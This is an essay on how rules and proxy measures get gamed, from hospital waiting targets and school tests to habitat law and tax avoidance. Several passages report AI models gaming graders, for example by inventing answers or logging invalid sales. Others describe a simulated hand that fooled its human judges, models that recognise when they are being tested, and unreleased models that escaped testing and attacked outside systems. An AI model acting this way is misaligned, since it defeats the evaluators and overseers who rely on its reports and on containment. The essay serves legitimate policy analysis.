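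The ambulance data can't show how much of the improvement was real, because the services recorded their own times. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, avoids this problem by looking at deaths, which a hospital cannot easily reclassify. It studies a target that required English hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours. The paper estimates what waits would have been without the target by fitting a smooth curve to the waits far from the four-hour mark. The target shortened affected patients' waits by about 19 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, since doctors ordered more treatment and admitted more patients as the deadline approached. But mortality among affected patients fell by 14 per cent, which suggests that a target can be worth having even if it causes some gaming.

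In American schools, researchers can compare scores on tests with and without consequences. Under a policy Chicago introduced in 1996, pupils with low scores could be made to repeat a year, and schools with too many of them went on probation. Brian Jacob found in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) that scores on the test used for the policy rose sharply compared with Chicago's earlier trend and with other Midwestern cities. Among younger pupils, however, scores on a separate, low-stakes state exam did not rise. Schools also placed more children in special education and spent less time on science and social studies, which the policy didn't count.

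The gap was even wider in Kentucky. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998) found that fourth-grade reading scores on the state's own test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while scores on the national assessment did not improve. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for outright cheating by searching Chicago's records for classrooms with suspicious runs of identical answers and large score gains that vanished the following year. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year.

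Test-based accountability has also produced real learning. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required it in every state, including many that already had it. Dee and Jacob (2011) compared the other states with these early adopters, using scores on the national assessment, where schools had little to gain from high scores. They found that by 2007 the Act had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, but they found no gain in reading.

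### Reasoning models

Experiments on AI models can vary the pressure on a measure more precisely than studies of hospitals or schools. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which an unintended action would score well. In one, a model had to complete a batch of written tasks, but one task file was empty. Information available to the model showed that the grading program checked only loosely for an answer in the right format. Inventing an answer without mentioning that the task was missing counted as gaming. In another setting, the model could reach its quarterly sales quota only by logging invalid sales. All the leading models tested, mostly from 2025, gamed at least some of the time in a majority of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least.

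The researchers then compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and coding problems that a computer can mark. In every pair, the second model gamed more often than the first, by 32 to 170 per cent. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and by 43 per cent in the others. The rise outside coding suggests that heavy training against checkable scores can encourage gaming on tasks quite unlike those used in training.

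Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Reinforcement learning also does not automatically lead to cheating, since EleutherAI had difficulty using it to get models to cheat. Telling a model not to exploit its environment, or letting it decline the task, reduced gaming substantially but did not stop it.

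An earlier experiment traced the point at which a proxy gives out. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), let one large model stand in for human judgement and called its verdict the gold score. They trained other models to imitate those verdicts and then optimized a language model against the imitations. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. When the optimizer worked by picking the best of many candidate answers, the gold score roughly followed

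*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the optimizer has moved from its starting behaviour, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. A proxy that fails late has a large α and a small β. Larger imitators and those trained on more data did better in this respect. Regulators don't normally have a gold score, but they can sometimes get one for a small sample, for example by sending inspectors to a few sites to check whether the paperwork is accurate.

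### Proxies that last

How long a proxy stays useful depends partly on how large its errors can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, shows that if errors are independent of quality and very large ones are rare enough (a thin-tailed distribution), selecting for higher scores keeps raising true quality. If very large errors are more common, an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme quality, and expected quality can fall back to the average.

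Suppose that one in every hundred candidates from the regressional example knows a trick that adds 6 points, and that knowing it is unrelated to quality.

| Score | Expected quality if nobody uses the trick | Share of this score's holders who used it | Expected quality overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.05% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 80% | 0.1 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 99% | 0.04 |

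A regulator who rewarded the highest scores would mostly reward the trick, and would do better to pick people who scored 3. Expected quality recovers at scores well above 6 because this trick adds a fixed amount, but it may not recover when errors have no upper limit. The regulator can limit the damage by giving no extra credit above a certain score, or by auditing the highest scorers first.

A proxy also lasts longer if improving it advances the rule's purpose. The four-hour target probably worked for this reason. Gruber and his co-authors found suggestive evidence that the shorter waits, rather than the additional admissions, saved lives, so a hospital that hurried patients through only to meet the target still did them some good. Taking algebra early had no such effect on later success, at least for the pupils whom the district moved into it.

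Another protection is to combine measures so that gaming one shows up in another. A target for follow-up appointments would have exposed how the Bristol hospital was meeting its target for first appointments. The additional measure has to cover something the existing one omits, and preferably have a different weakness. Two multiple-choice tests of the same skills, for example, would reward the same drilling.

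Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that choosing proxies well will be enough for general-purpose AI. They argue that training never exactly satisfies its objective, and that the objective never exactly captures what the developer wants. Formal results show that such gaps can become disastrous under strong optimization, and a developer who cannot describe the gap mathematically cannot know in advance how much optimization is too much. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization itself.

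The conclusion depends on whether the damage is reversible. A school district can discover that a test has stopped working, replace it and lose a few years. Loss of control over an AI system might not allow a second attempt, which makes the case for a limit much stronger, though that limit would also have to be based on some measure.

### A yardstick for limits on AI

Existing laws mostly measure the computing power used to train a model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had been trained with less, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had made computing power a weaker proxy for capability, without developers needing to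 game the rule.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a replacement in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models learn to predict text in pretraining, the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to its average loss. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone calling a coin toss.

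OpenAI published the average loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company measured it on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had held out of training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. The chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers promise not to cross a common limit on this loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. He did not say where the first limit should be, but expected new transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, in the company's *People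 must remain in control of the future*.

Perplexity is an attractive proxy because it reduces broad ability to one number and saturates more slowly than an ordinary benchmark, on which good models soon score near 100 per cent. A fall in perplexity may also indicate abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that it omits everything a model learns after pretraining. The table shows OpenAI's loss figures beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

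| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, the more capable model. Loss therefore gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (Kaplan, quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's longer record, in which pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

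Since early 2026 the mismatch has been reversed. Cotra and colleagues found loss falling about seven times faster than before, but the capability index has not sped up to match. This shows that the relationship between loss and capability was unstable even before anyone used loss as a target, so a limit that suits one year's training methods may be set at the wrong level for the next year's.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily game the measure by making a model look worse than it is, since the limit would restrict models that predict too well. 凤凰网 lists several methods from Kaplan's essay, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or training partly on a different objective. These could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. The developer would lose almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. A company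 that wanted to look weak on a broad capability index, however, would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A developer could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would spot that at once, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was gaming or ordinary research.

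Even honest developers would need to agree on units. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, and a rule that stops training when loss per token falls below 0.9 would stop only the second. Dividing by characters instead gives both models a loss of 0.2 per character. OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were easy. Manheim also thinks that pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, though trivial to sabotage on a known set of text.

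The third objection is that if a limit covered only pretraining, developers could take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. Its automated audits of four recent models gave the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, a misalignment score of 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. The open-model comparisons by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also support the objection, since further reinforcement learning increased gaming in all four pairs. On the other hand, models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

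Both proposals come from companies that the limit would bind. Kaplan's first objection is the best supported, because OpenAI's own loss figures support it, but it shows that the measure is incomplete rather than useless. Larsen and colleagues would accept a perplexity limit as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expect developers to amend it as people find ways around it. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. External evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. An index for finished models would have caught o3, and a developer could not lower its score on the index as easily as it could raise loss. Pachocki's proposal allows for such an index, since it would base the limits on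 "perplexity and other measurements".

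## Deciding how precisely to state what is protected

After choosing a measure, a regulator has to decide how exactly to word it. People can't obey a rule they don't understand, so the usual advice is to be as clear as possible. Clear wording also saves work for people who want to get around the rule.

### What a clear statement gives away

A clear statement of what the regulator wants to preserve can help someone defeat its purpose in four ways. It shows where the prohibition ends, so a party can stop just short of breaking it. Its omissions show what nobody is protecting. It may reveal where the protected thing is. It also gives an optimizer a computable target, which the optimizer can meet in appearance only. These problems need different remedies; vaguer wording can obscure where a prohibition ends, for instance, but it does nothing about a published map of nesting sites.

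Five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 to stop a race in battleships. To keep cruisers from growing into battleships under another name, they also capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Most existing cruisers were smaller, but within a few years all five navies were building ships as close to both limits as their designers could manage, and a race in cruisers followed. A vaguer ban on "unduly large" cruisers would not have given the navies a common size to aim at, but inspectors would have had no specific limit to check ships against.

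Omissions are harder to see because they are not in the text. A list of protected things also implies which things are unprotected. Courts sometimes reinforce this by presuming that legislators who named some items meant to exclude the rest. An express exemption goes further because it states where the rule stops, so the regulated party doesn't have to infer it.

### The AI Act's research exemption

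In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and broken into the systems of three organisations. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build the most advanced models to assess the harm those models could do and take steps to limit it. But under Article 2, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that some lawyers had concluded the exemption puts this kind of testing out of the regulator's reach.

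The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how this applies to a test that was meant to be contained but was not. The European Commission told MLex that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

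The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the difficulty arises because the Act was designed as a product law, so much depends on when a product reaches the market. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

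This case shows how a developer could game the exemption, but it isn't an example of gaming, because neither company is known to have relied on the exemption when it planned its tests. On the lawyers' reading, a developer who wanted to avoid the Act could keep its most capable model in testing for longer and use it inside the company. The exemption treats market release as the point when a model can first hurt outsiders, but the summer's incidents showed that this can happen earlier. Rewording the developer's duties would not fix this, because the exemption would still limit which models they cover. A duty that applies at every stage, such as liability for anything the model does outside its test environment, would address the problem better.

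### Woodpeckers and rare lizards

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to harm a listed animal, and officials and the Supreme Court took "harm" to include damaging its habitat. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a listed species of the American South, usually nests in pines more than 70 years old but sometimes uses 40-year-old trees. Under guidelines from 1985, a landowner with a colony had to keep between 60 and 300 acres of pine for it. Keeping 200 acres meant giving up timber worth between $30,000 and $200,000. An owner with the same trees but no woodpeckers could cut them all. Owners could therefore learn from the rule both what attracted the bird and how to avoid the duty, by felling the pines before any woodpeckers moved in. The National Association of Home Builders called this the "scorched earth" technique in a 1996 guide for property developers.

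In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) tested whether owners did this, using data on 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. They estimated that an owner with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1 per cent chance of harvesting a 50-year-old stand in that period. The chance rose to 50.9 per cent with 171 colonies nearby, as in the areas where the birds were most common. On average, stands were also harvested about three years younger in areas with many colonies than in areas with few. Lueck and Michael suspect that a few owners changed their plans a lot, since the same average would result if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70.

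The early felling removed enough habitat for between 25 and 76 colonies, under ideal assumptions about where the birds might have settled. In the Sandhills, which has the most woodpeckers in the state, it removed habitat for between 21 and 67 colonies. Private land there had held 84 colonies in the early 1980s. Lueck and Michael could not determine whether the Act did the woodpecker more harm than good, because it also stopped owners with existing colonies from felling, and nobody knows how many trees that saved.

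These owners only had to know what kind of habitat the rule protected. In other cases, officials have told owners which land could be restricted. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes how the Fish and Wildlife Service told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that it was looking for woodpecker habitat to map, and landowners began cutting down mature pines. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found that owners of habitat land brought development forward by about a year after events likely to make them fear restrictions. Parcels of habitat also lost value when the authorities published the map.

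Changing what owners stood to lose seems to have worked better than hiding the rule would have. In 1995 the Service introduced its Safe Harbor programme, in which a landowner agrees to maintain the number of woodpeckers already on the property. If more arrive, the owner may remove their nesting trees after giving 60 days' notice, according to News From The States. In a follow-up study, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early felling in the 1990s. Safe Harbor can't fully explain this, because the Service had also drafted guidelines in 1992 that roughly halved the acreage an owner had to keep.

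Criminals can use location data too. *Do not publish* (Lindenmayer and Scheele, 2017) reports that poachers have targeted more than 20 newly described reptile species and may have driven some of them to extinction in the wild. The two ecologists' own research permits required them to upload sightings of the pink-tailed worm-lizard, an endangered Australian species, to a public wildlife atlas. Soon afterwards, farmers caught trespassers looking for the lizard, and these visitors damaged the rocky outcrops where it lives. *The Rush for the Rare*, a study of the European pet trade, found that collectors of rare animals could use scientific papers to trace every species it examined.

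Lindenmayer and Scheele propose that scientists withhold the location of a species that fetches a high price, give only a broad area where the risk is moderate, and publish everything where it is low. Secrecy has drawbacks, since conservationists use the same records to oppose building projects and other scientists need them to check results. *Reproducibility in ecology and evolution*, a set of standards for sharing data, suggests that making locations less precise is usually enough to prevent harm.

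A regulator can borrow this approach because it can state a rule without listing what the rule protects. The ban on disturbing worm-lizards has to be public and exact, but the wildlife agency can keep the list of their outcrops to itself. Bank supervisors make a similar choice when they decide how much of a stress test to disclose. The approach fails when people need to know the location to obey the rule. A farmer who doesn't know the lizards are there may plough up their outcrop.

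### Satisfying a rule in appearance

In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. They showed people pairs of short video clips of the hand and asked which looked better. The judges wanted the hand to grasp the object, but the reward depended on how the grasp looked from one angle, so the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object and only appeared to hold it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

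Precise wording makes such substitutions easier to find because a machine can quickly check whether the rule was followed. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot's medical answers to be well supported, and requires a link after every medical claim. A program can check for links thousands of times an hour. In training, a link to an irrelevant page earns as much reward as a link to a good study and is easier to produce, so the model may drift towards irrelevant links. A doctor who read the sources would notice, but no developer could afford to have a doctor read every answer.

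The developer could go back to the vaguer instruction, "support your claims well", but this helps less than it would with a human employee. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, so somebody has to write or train a grader to apply the instruction. The model then learns to give answers that the grader scores highly, however loosely the developer worded the instruction. During training, a standard therefore works as intended only to the extent that the grader can judge well whether an answer meets it.

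### How much vagueness helps

When a firm doesn't know exactly what a rule allows, it may leave a wider safety margin. The size of that margin depends on how uncertain the firm is, and a small calculation shows that the effect of uncertainty reverses.

Suppose a rule caps some harmful but profitable activity. Every unit by which a firm stays below the cap costs it 1, and a breach costs it 40. The wording is loose, so a court might put the cap anywhere up to *s* units above or below the firm's best guess, with every position equally likely. If the firm keeps a margin of *m* below its best guess, it commits a breach only if the court's cap turns out more than *m* units lower than expected. The probability of that is (*s* − *m*)/2*s*, so the firm's expected cost is

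*m* + 40(*s* − *m*)/(2*s*)

Assume the firm chooses a margin between 0 and *s*. A larger margin would add no safety, and going beyond the firm's own best guess would look like a deliberate breach. Each unit of margin costs 1 and saves 20/*s* in expected penalties, so the firm keeps the full margin if *s* is below 20 and no margin if *s* is above 20.

| Uncertainty (*s*) | Margin the firm keeps | Chance of a breach | Firm's expected cost |
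|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 30 | 0 | 50% | 20 |

With an uncertainty of 30, complete safety would cost the firm 30, while keeping no margin costs it 20 on average. The firm therefore keeps no margin and breaches the rule half the time. It makes this choice whenever the uncertainty exceeds half the penalty, so a regulator who can impose heavier penalties can also use vaguer wording. If a breach cost 80, the same firm would keep the full margin of 30.

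Enforcement also changes the answer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) notes that regulators tend to pursue the worst offenders, and might act against a company that overstated its earnings by 30 per cent before one that did so by 10 per cent. Suppose, in the example, the chance of a penalty rises steadily with the size of the breach until a penalty is certain at 10 units over the line. The firm then halves its margins, to 1 when *s* is 2 and to 5 when *s* is 10, because it expects to get away with small breaches.

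A firm that keeps a 10-unit margin also gives up activity that the rule may well allow, and if that activity is, say, lending to small businesses, its customers lose too. Firms differ in how uncertain they are, because a large company can pay lawyers to narrow its own *s*, while a small one has to live with the vagueness the drafter left.

### A simulation of firms that learn

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated learning firms under rules of different clarity. Each run had 80 firms over 240 periods. In every period, each firm chose one of seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the rule required, through testing the boundary and exploiting loopholes, to open breach. Firms learned by reinforcement which strategies paid, and they copied profitable competitors. Consumers chose between firms on price, quality, reputation and perceived risk. The study simulated each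 type of regulation 30 times and averaged results over the last 30 per cent of the periods.

The simulation separately measures the share of firms whose actual conduct is just inside the legal line and the share that appear to be there according to the regulator's measurements. Those measurements become more precise as the rule becomes clearer, so more firms could appear to be just inside the line even if none had moved.

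| Type of regulation | Share of firms near the line | Share that appear near it | Harm to consumers | Amount of rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Clear, fixed | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Clear, updated after harm or crowding | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Clear, set by a regulator that learns | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Clear, with anti-gaming design | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.177 | 0.200 |

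Clearer rules raised the share of firms near the line from 0.367 to 0.411 and harm from 0.175 to 0.202. The share that appeared near the line rose much more, so a regulator using only her own data would have overestimated the change in conduct.

These results follow largely from He's assumptions that clearer rules also make firms copy each other more, adjust faster and do more harm when they exploit loopholes. When He made only the regulator's measurements more precise and left everything else as it was under vague rules, the share near the line was 0.376 and harm was 0.179, barely above the figures for vague rules. Turning off the extra copying under clear rules removed roughly a third of the rise in harm. Tricks plausibly spread faster under clear rules, but He assumed this and did not measure it in any industry. He calls the results a demonstration of a mechanism, not estimates of how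 real firms behave.

Some details fit the theory poorly. When the rules became clearer, the share of firms using the loophole strategy fell from 0.145 to 0.114, but the rate of formal violations rose from 0.223 to 0.271. Enforcement in this market is weak, and even with higher penalties, open breach made up nearly half of firms' behaviour under clear, fixed rules. The model is therefore less informative about industries where firms look for loopholes because breaking the rule outright is too risky.

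He's comparison of remedies is more useful, because all four clear regimes share the same assumptions about clarity. Updating the rule reduced harm a little, but firms moved with the line and crowded at it almost as much as before. A regulator that learned by trial and error reduced harm more, but it changed the rules more than ten times as much as the ordinary updating regime. The anti-gaming design kept the expected number of audits the same, made their allocation partly random, and added what He calls an outcome guardrail, which starts a review when a noisy, partly delayed measure of actual harm gets too high, even if the firm has met the terms of the rule.

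Nearly all the benefit came from the guardrail. Removing it raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179. With neither feature, increasing audits by a third left harm at 0.196. The guardrail works in the simulation because the regulator can see harm, however imperfectly, and He expects it to help less where she can't. Even the full design only brought harm under clear rules back down to about the level under vague ones. A regulator would choose clear rules for their other advantages, which the simulation doesn't count.

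He argues that a government should use randomness to decide whom inspectors visit, but never to create a hidden law. When a guardrail is triggered, the firm should face a review or lose some legal protection, and it should receive notice and reasons that it can contest.

Judging a firm by outcomes can also punish it for bad luck. A lender may make sensible loans just before a recession and see many of them default. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) argues that regulators can avoid this problem when lenders use algorithms, because a trained model is a fixed mathematical object. A regulator can test the lending policy itself before anyone uses it. A human loan officer usually can't be tested this way, because nobody can write down in full how he will decide. Testing a model takes more resources than counting defaults, and it works best when the borrowers in the test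 data resemble those who later apply.

### What precision is for

The case for precise rules is strong, and it begins with fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out what is illegal before they do it. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for an ordinary person to understand. Precise rules also make equal treatment easier, as with Schauer's speed limit, and they take less work to enforce. A camera can enforce that limit, but a court may need days of evidence to decide whether a company acted reasonably.

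The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against accessing a computer "without authorization", shows the risk of not stating precisely what a law protects. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* sums up its effect as a ban on "doing bad things with a computer". In 2008 a jury in Los Angeles convicted a woman of misdemeanours under the Act after she helped set up a fake profile on the social network MySpace, against its terms of service. The judge threw out the verdict the next year because the prosecution's reading would have made the law unconstitutionally vague. A federal appeals court later warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". If nearly everyone breaks a law, prosecutors in effect choose whom it applies to. The Supreme Court did not settle the meaning of "exceeds authorized access" until 2021, 25 years after Congress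 enacted the current provision.

The unclear scope of the AI Act's research exemption also affects people who have no wish to exploit it. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that ordinary scientific publication can bring researchers under the Act in many more cases than the AI community realises. A university group that posts its model online may take on legal duties without knowing it, while a large developer with a legal department can plan for the uncertainty.

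### Rules against standards

The economic comparison of rules and standards comes from Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow argued that a rule costs more to write, because a legislator settles its content once, while a standard costs more to apply, because courts work out its content case by case. The choice therefore depends on how often the question will come up.

Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to draft and 1 to apply in each case, and a standard costs 100 to draft and 10 to apply. Their total costs are equal after 100 cases, and from then on the rule is cheaper. This is why speed limits are rules, while the law on unusual accidents relies on "reasonable care". But the calculation assumes that the rule lasts. If gaming forces the regulator to redraft the rule at full cost after every 80 cases, it never becomes cheaper than the standard. Software that finds loopholes quickly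 will shorten the time between redrafts.

Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan studied such gaming in British company accounts and called it "creative compliance", meaning the use of the law's wording to escape its control without breaking it. In the 1980s a parent company had to include a subsidiary's debts in the group's accounts, and the law defined a subsidiary partly by whether the parent could appoint most of its directors. A parent could appoint exactly half the directors and give them more than half the votes. It then controlled a company that was not legally its subsidiary, and could leave that company's debts out of the group's accounts. In 1989 Parliament changed the test to count the directors' votes and added broader ideas such as "dominant influence".

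Regulators can try to prevent gaming by using a standard instead of a precise rule, but McBarnet and Whelan, in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), doubted that it would remain a standard. Companies ask what "dominant influence" means, regulators issue guidance, courts decide cases, and the accumulated answers start to work like a precise rule. Firms also have good reason to demand that guidance, since they can't game a vague term as safely. A regulator who wants to keep a standard has to keep resisting reasonable requests for clarity.

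In *Rules and Principles* (2002), John Braithwaite argued that rules provide more certainty than broad principles when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is involved. In a complex and changing field with large economic interests, he argued, principles can provide more. Each new trick in such a field leads to a new rule, and the conflicts and gaps among the accumulated rules give lawyers more to exploit. Eventually nobody can predict which of several hundred provisions will decide a case, though most people could still say whether a scheme was honest.

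His best evidence comes from nursing homes, which he studied with Valerie Braithwaite and others. American inspectors worked with more than 500 detailed federal requirements, and Australian inspectors with 31 broad standards, one of which was that the home should be "homelike". When two Australian inspectors judged the same home independently, they agreed more reliably than American inspectors did. With so many requirements, the Americans tended to look for the few they knew best, so a home's result depended on which inspector came. The Australians also had to discuss each judgement with colleagues, staff and residents, which may explain their agreement as much as the broad wording does. Nursing homes have much less to gain from clever legal advice than banks do, so the result doesn't show that broad standards would withstand gaming in finance.

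Braithwaite thought that complex fields would have the most certainty if detailed rules were kept but made non-binding, under a binding principle. An honest firm can use the rules to see what will normally satisfy the principle, but a firm that follows them only in form can still be found in breach of it. He's outcome guardrail has a similar structure.

### Anti-avoidance rules and purpose clauses

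This arrangement is oldest in tax law. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel a tax advantage if a scheme follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. The general rule supplements the detailed tax rules, which remain as precise as before.

The Canadian case *Deans Knight* shows how the two layers fit together. A Canadian company may set its past losses against later profits, but not after someone else has acquired control of it. Control normally means enough votes to elect most of the board. In 2008, a company with about C$90 million of unused losses and other deductions made a deal with an investor, who gained much power over it through contracts but stayed below a majority of the votes. The company took up a new business, raised C$100 million and used the old losses to reduce its tax. In 2023, the Supreme Court of Canada accepted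 that the investor had not acquired control as defined, but disallowed the deductions because the deal defeated the purpose of the restriction.

The court kept the definition of control as exact as before. Thousands of ordinary companies can still count votes to find out whether it is met, and the uncertainty falls mainly on those who design a transaction to stop just short of it. This distributes doubt much better than the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act did. The approach has drawbacks, though. One judge dissented, arguing that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test and the majority was replacing it with a vague one. The ruling also came some 15 years after the deal, which is slow even for tax and would be far too slow for AI.

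Britain has tried to limit the discretion such a rule gives officials. Its version, in force since 2013, covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority must ask an independent panel for an opinion before using the rule, and the panel publishes its opinions without naming the taxpayers. These limits protect people who arrange their affairs sensibly, but they also keep the rule from covering moderately artificial schemes.

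A court can apply a rule like this only if it can work out the purpose that a scheme has defeated. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* therefore recommends that legislators state the law's purpose in a purpose clause. The clause can also require judges to read every other provision in light of that purpose, which binds even judges who normally stick to the literal text. The article acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. They probably help most with doubtful cases, such as whether an electric wheelchair is a vehicle. But gaming often relies on words whose meaning is clear, and a bare statement of purpose may not persuade a court to override them. Such a statement would probably not have changed the Rio ruling, for example.

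A drafter can make a precise rule harder to game by giving someone the power to act on its purpose. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. That threshold is easy to check and would be easy to stay under. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable, and a developer above it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission is willing to use its power to designate models, a developer gains little by staying just under the threshold.

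## Searching a draft rule for loopholes before it takes effect

A regulator with a draft rule can try to game it herself before anyone else does. Experts have long done this by hand. In December 2017, as Congress hurried through a major rewrite of American tax law, a group of tax specialists published a list of ways to game the House and Senate bills. Eleven days later, Avi-Yonah, Batchelder and colleagues (2017), in *The Games They Will Play*, reported on the compromise version, which they had reviewed over a weekend. Congress had closed some gaps, widened others and opened new ones. For example, a taxpayer in the top bracket would owe $40.80 on $100 of bond interest, but a company she owned would owe only $21, and she could postpone or sometimes avoid the further tax on taking the money out. A new deduction for business owners had become easier to exploit, because firms that owned buildings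 but paid no wages could now claim it. Congress passed the bill within days, and a search for loopholes helps only if someone has the time and the will to act on it.

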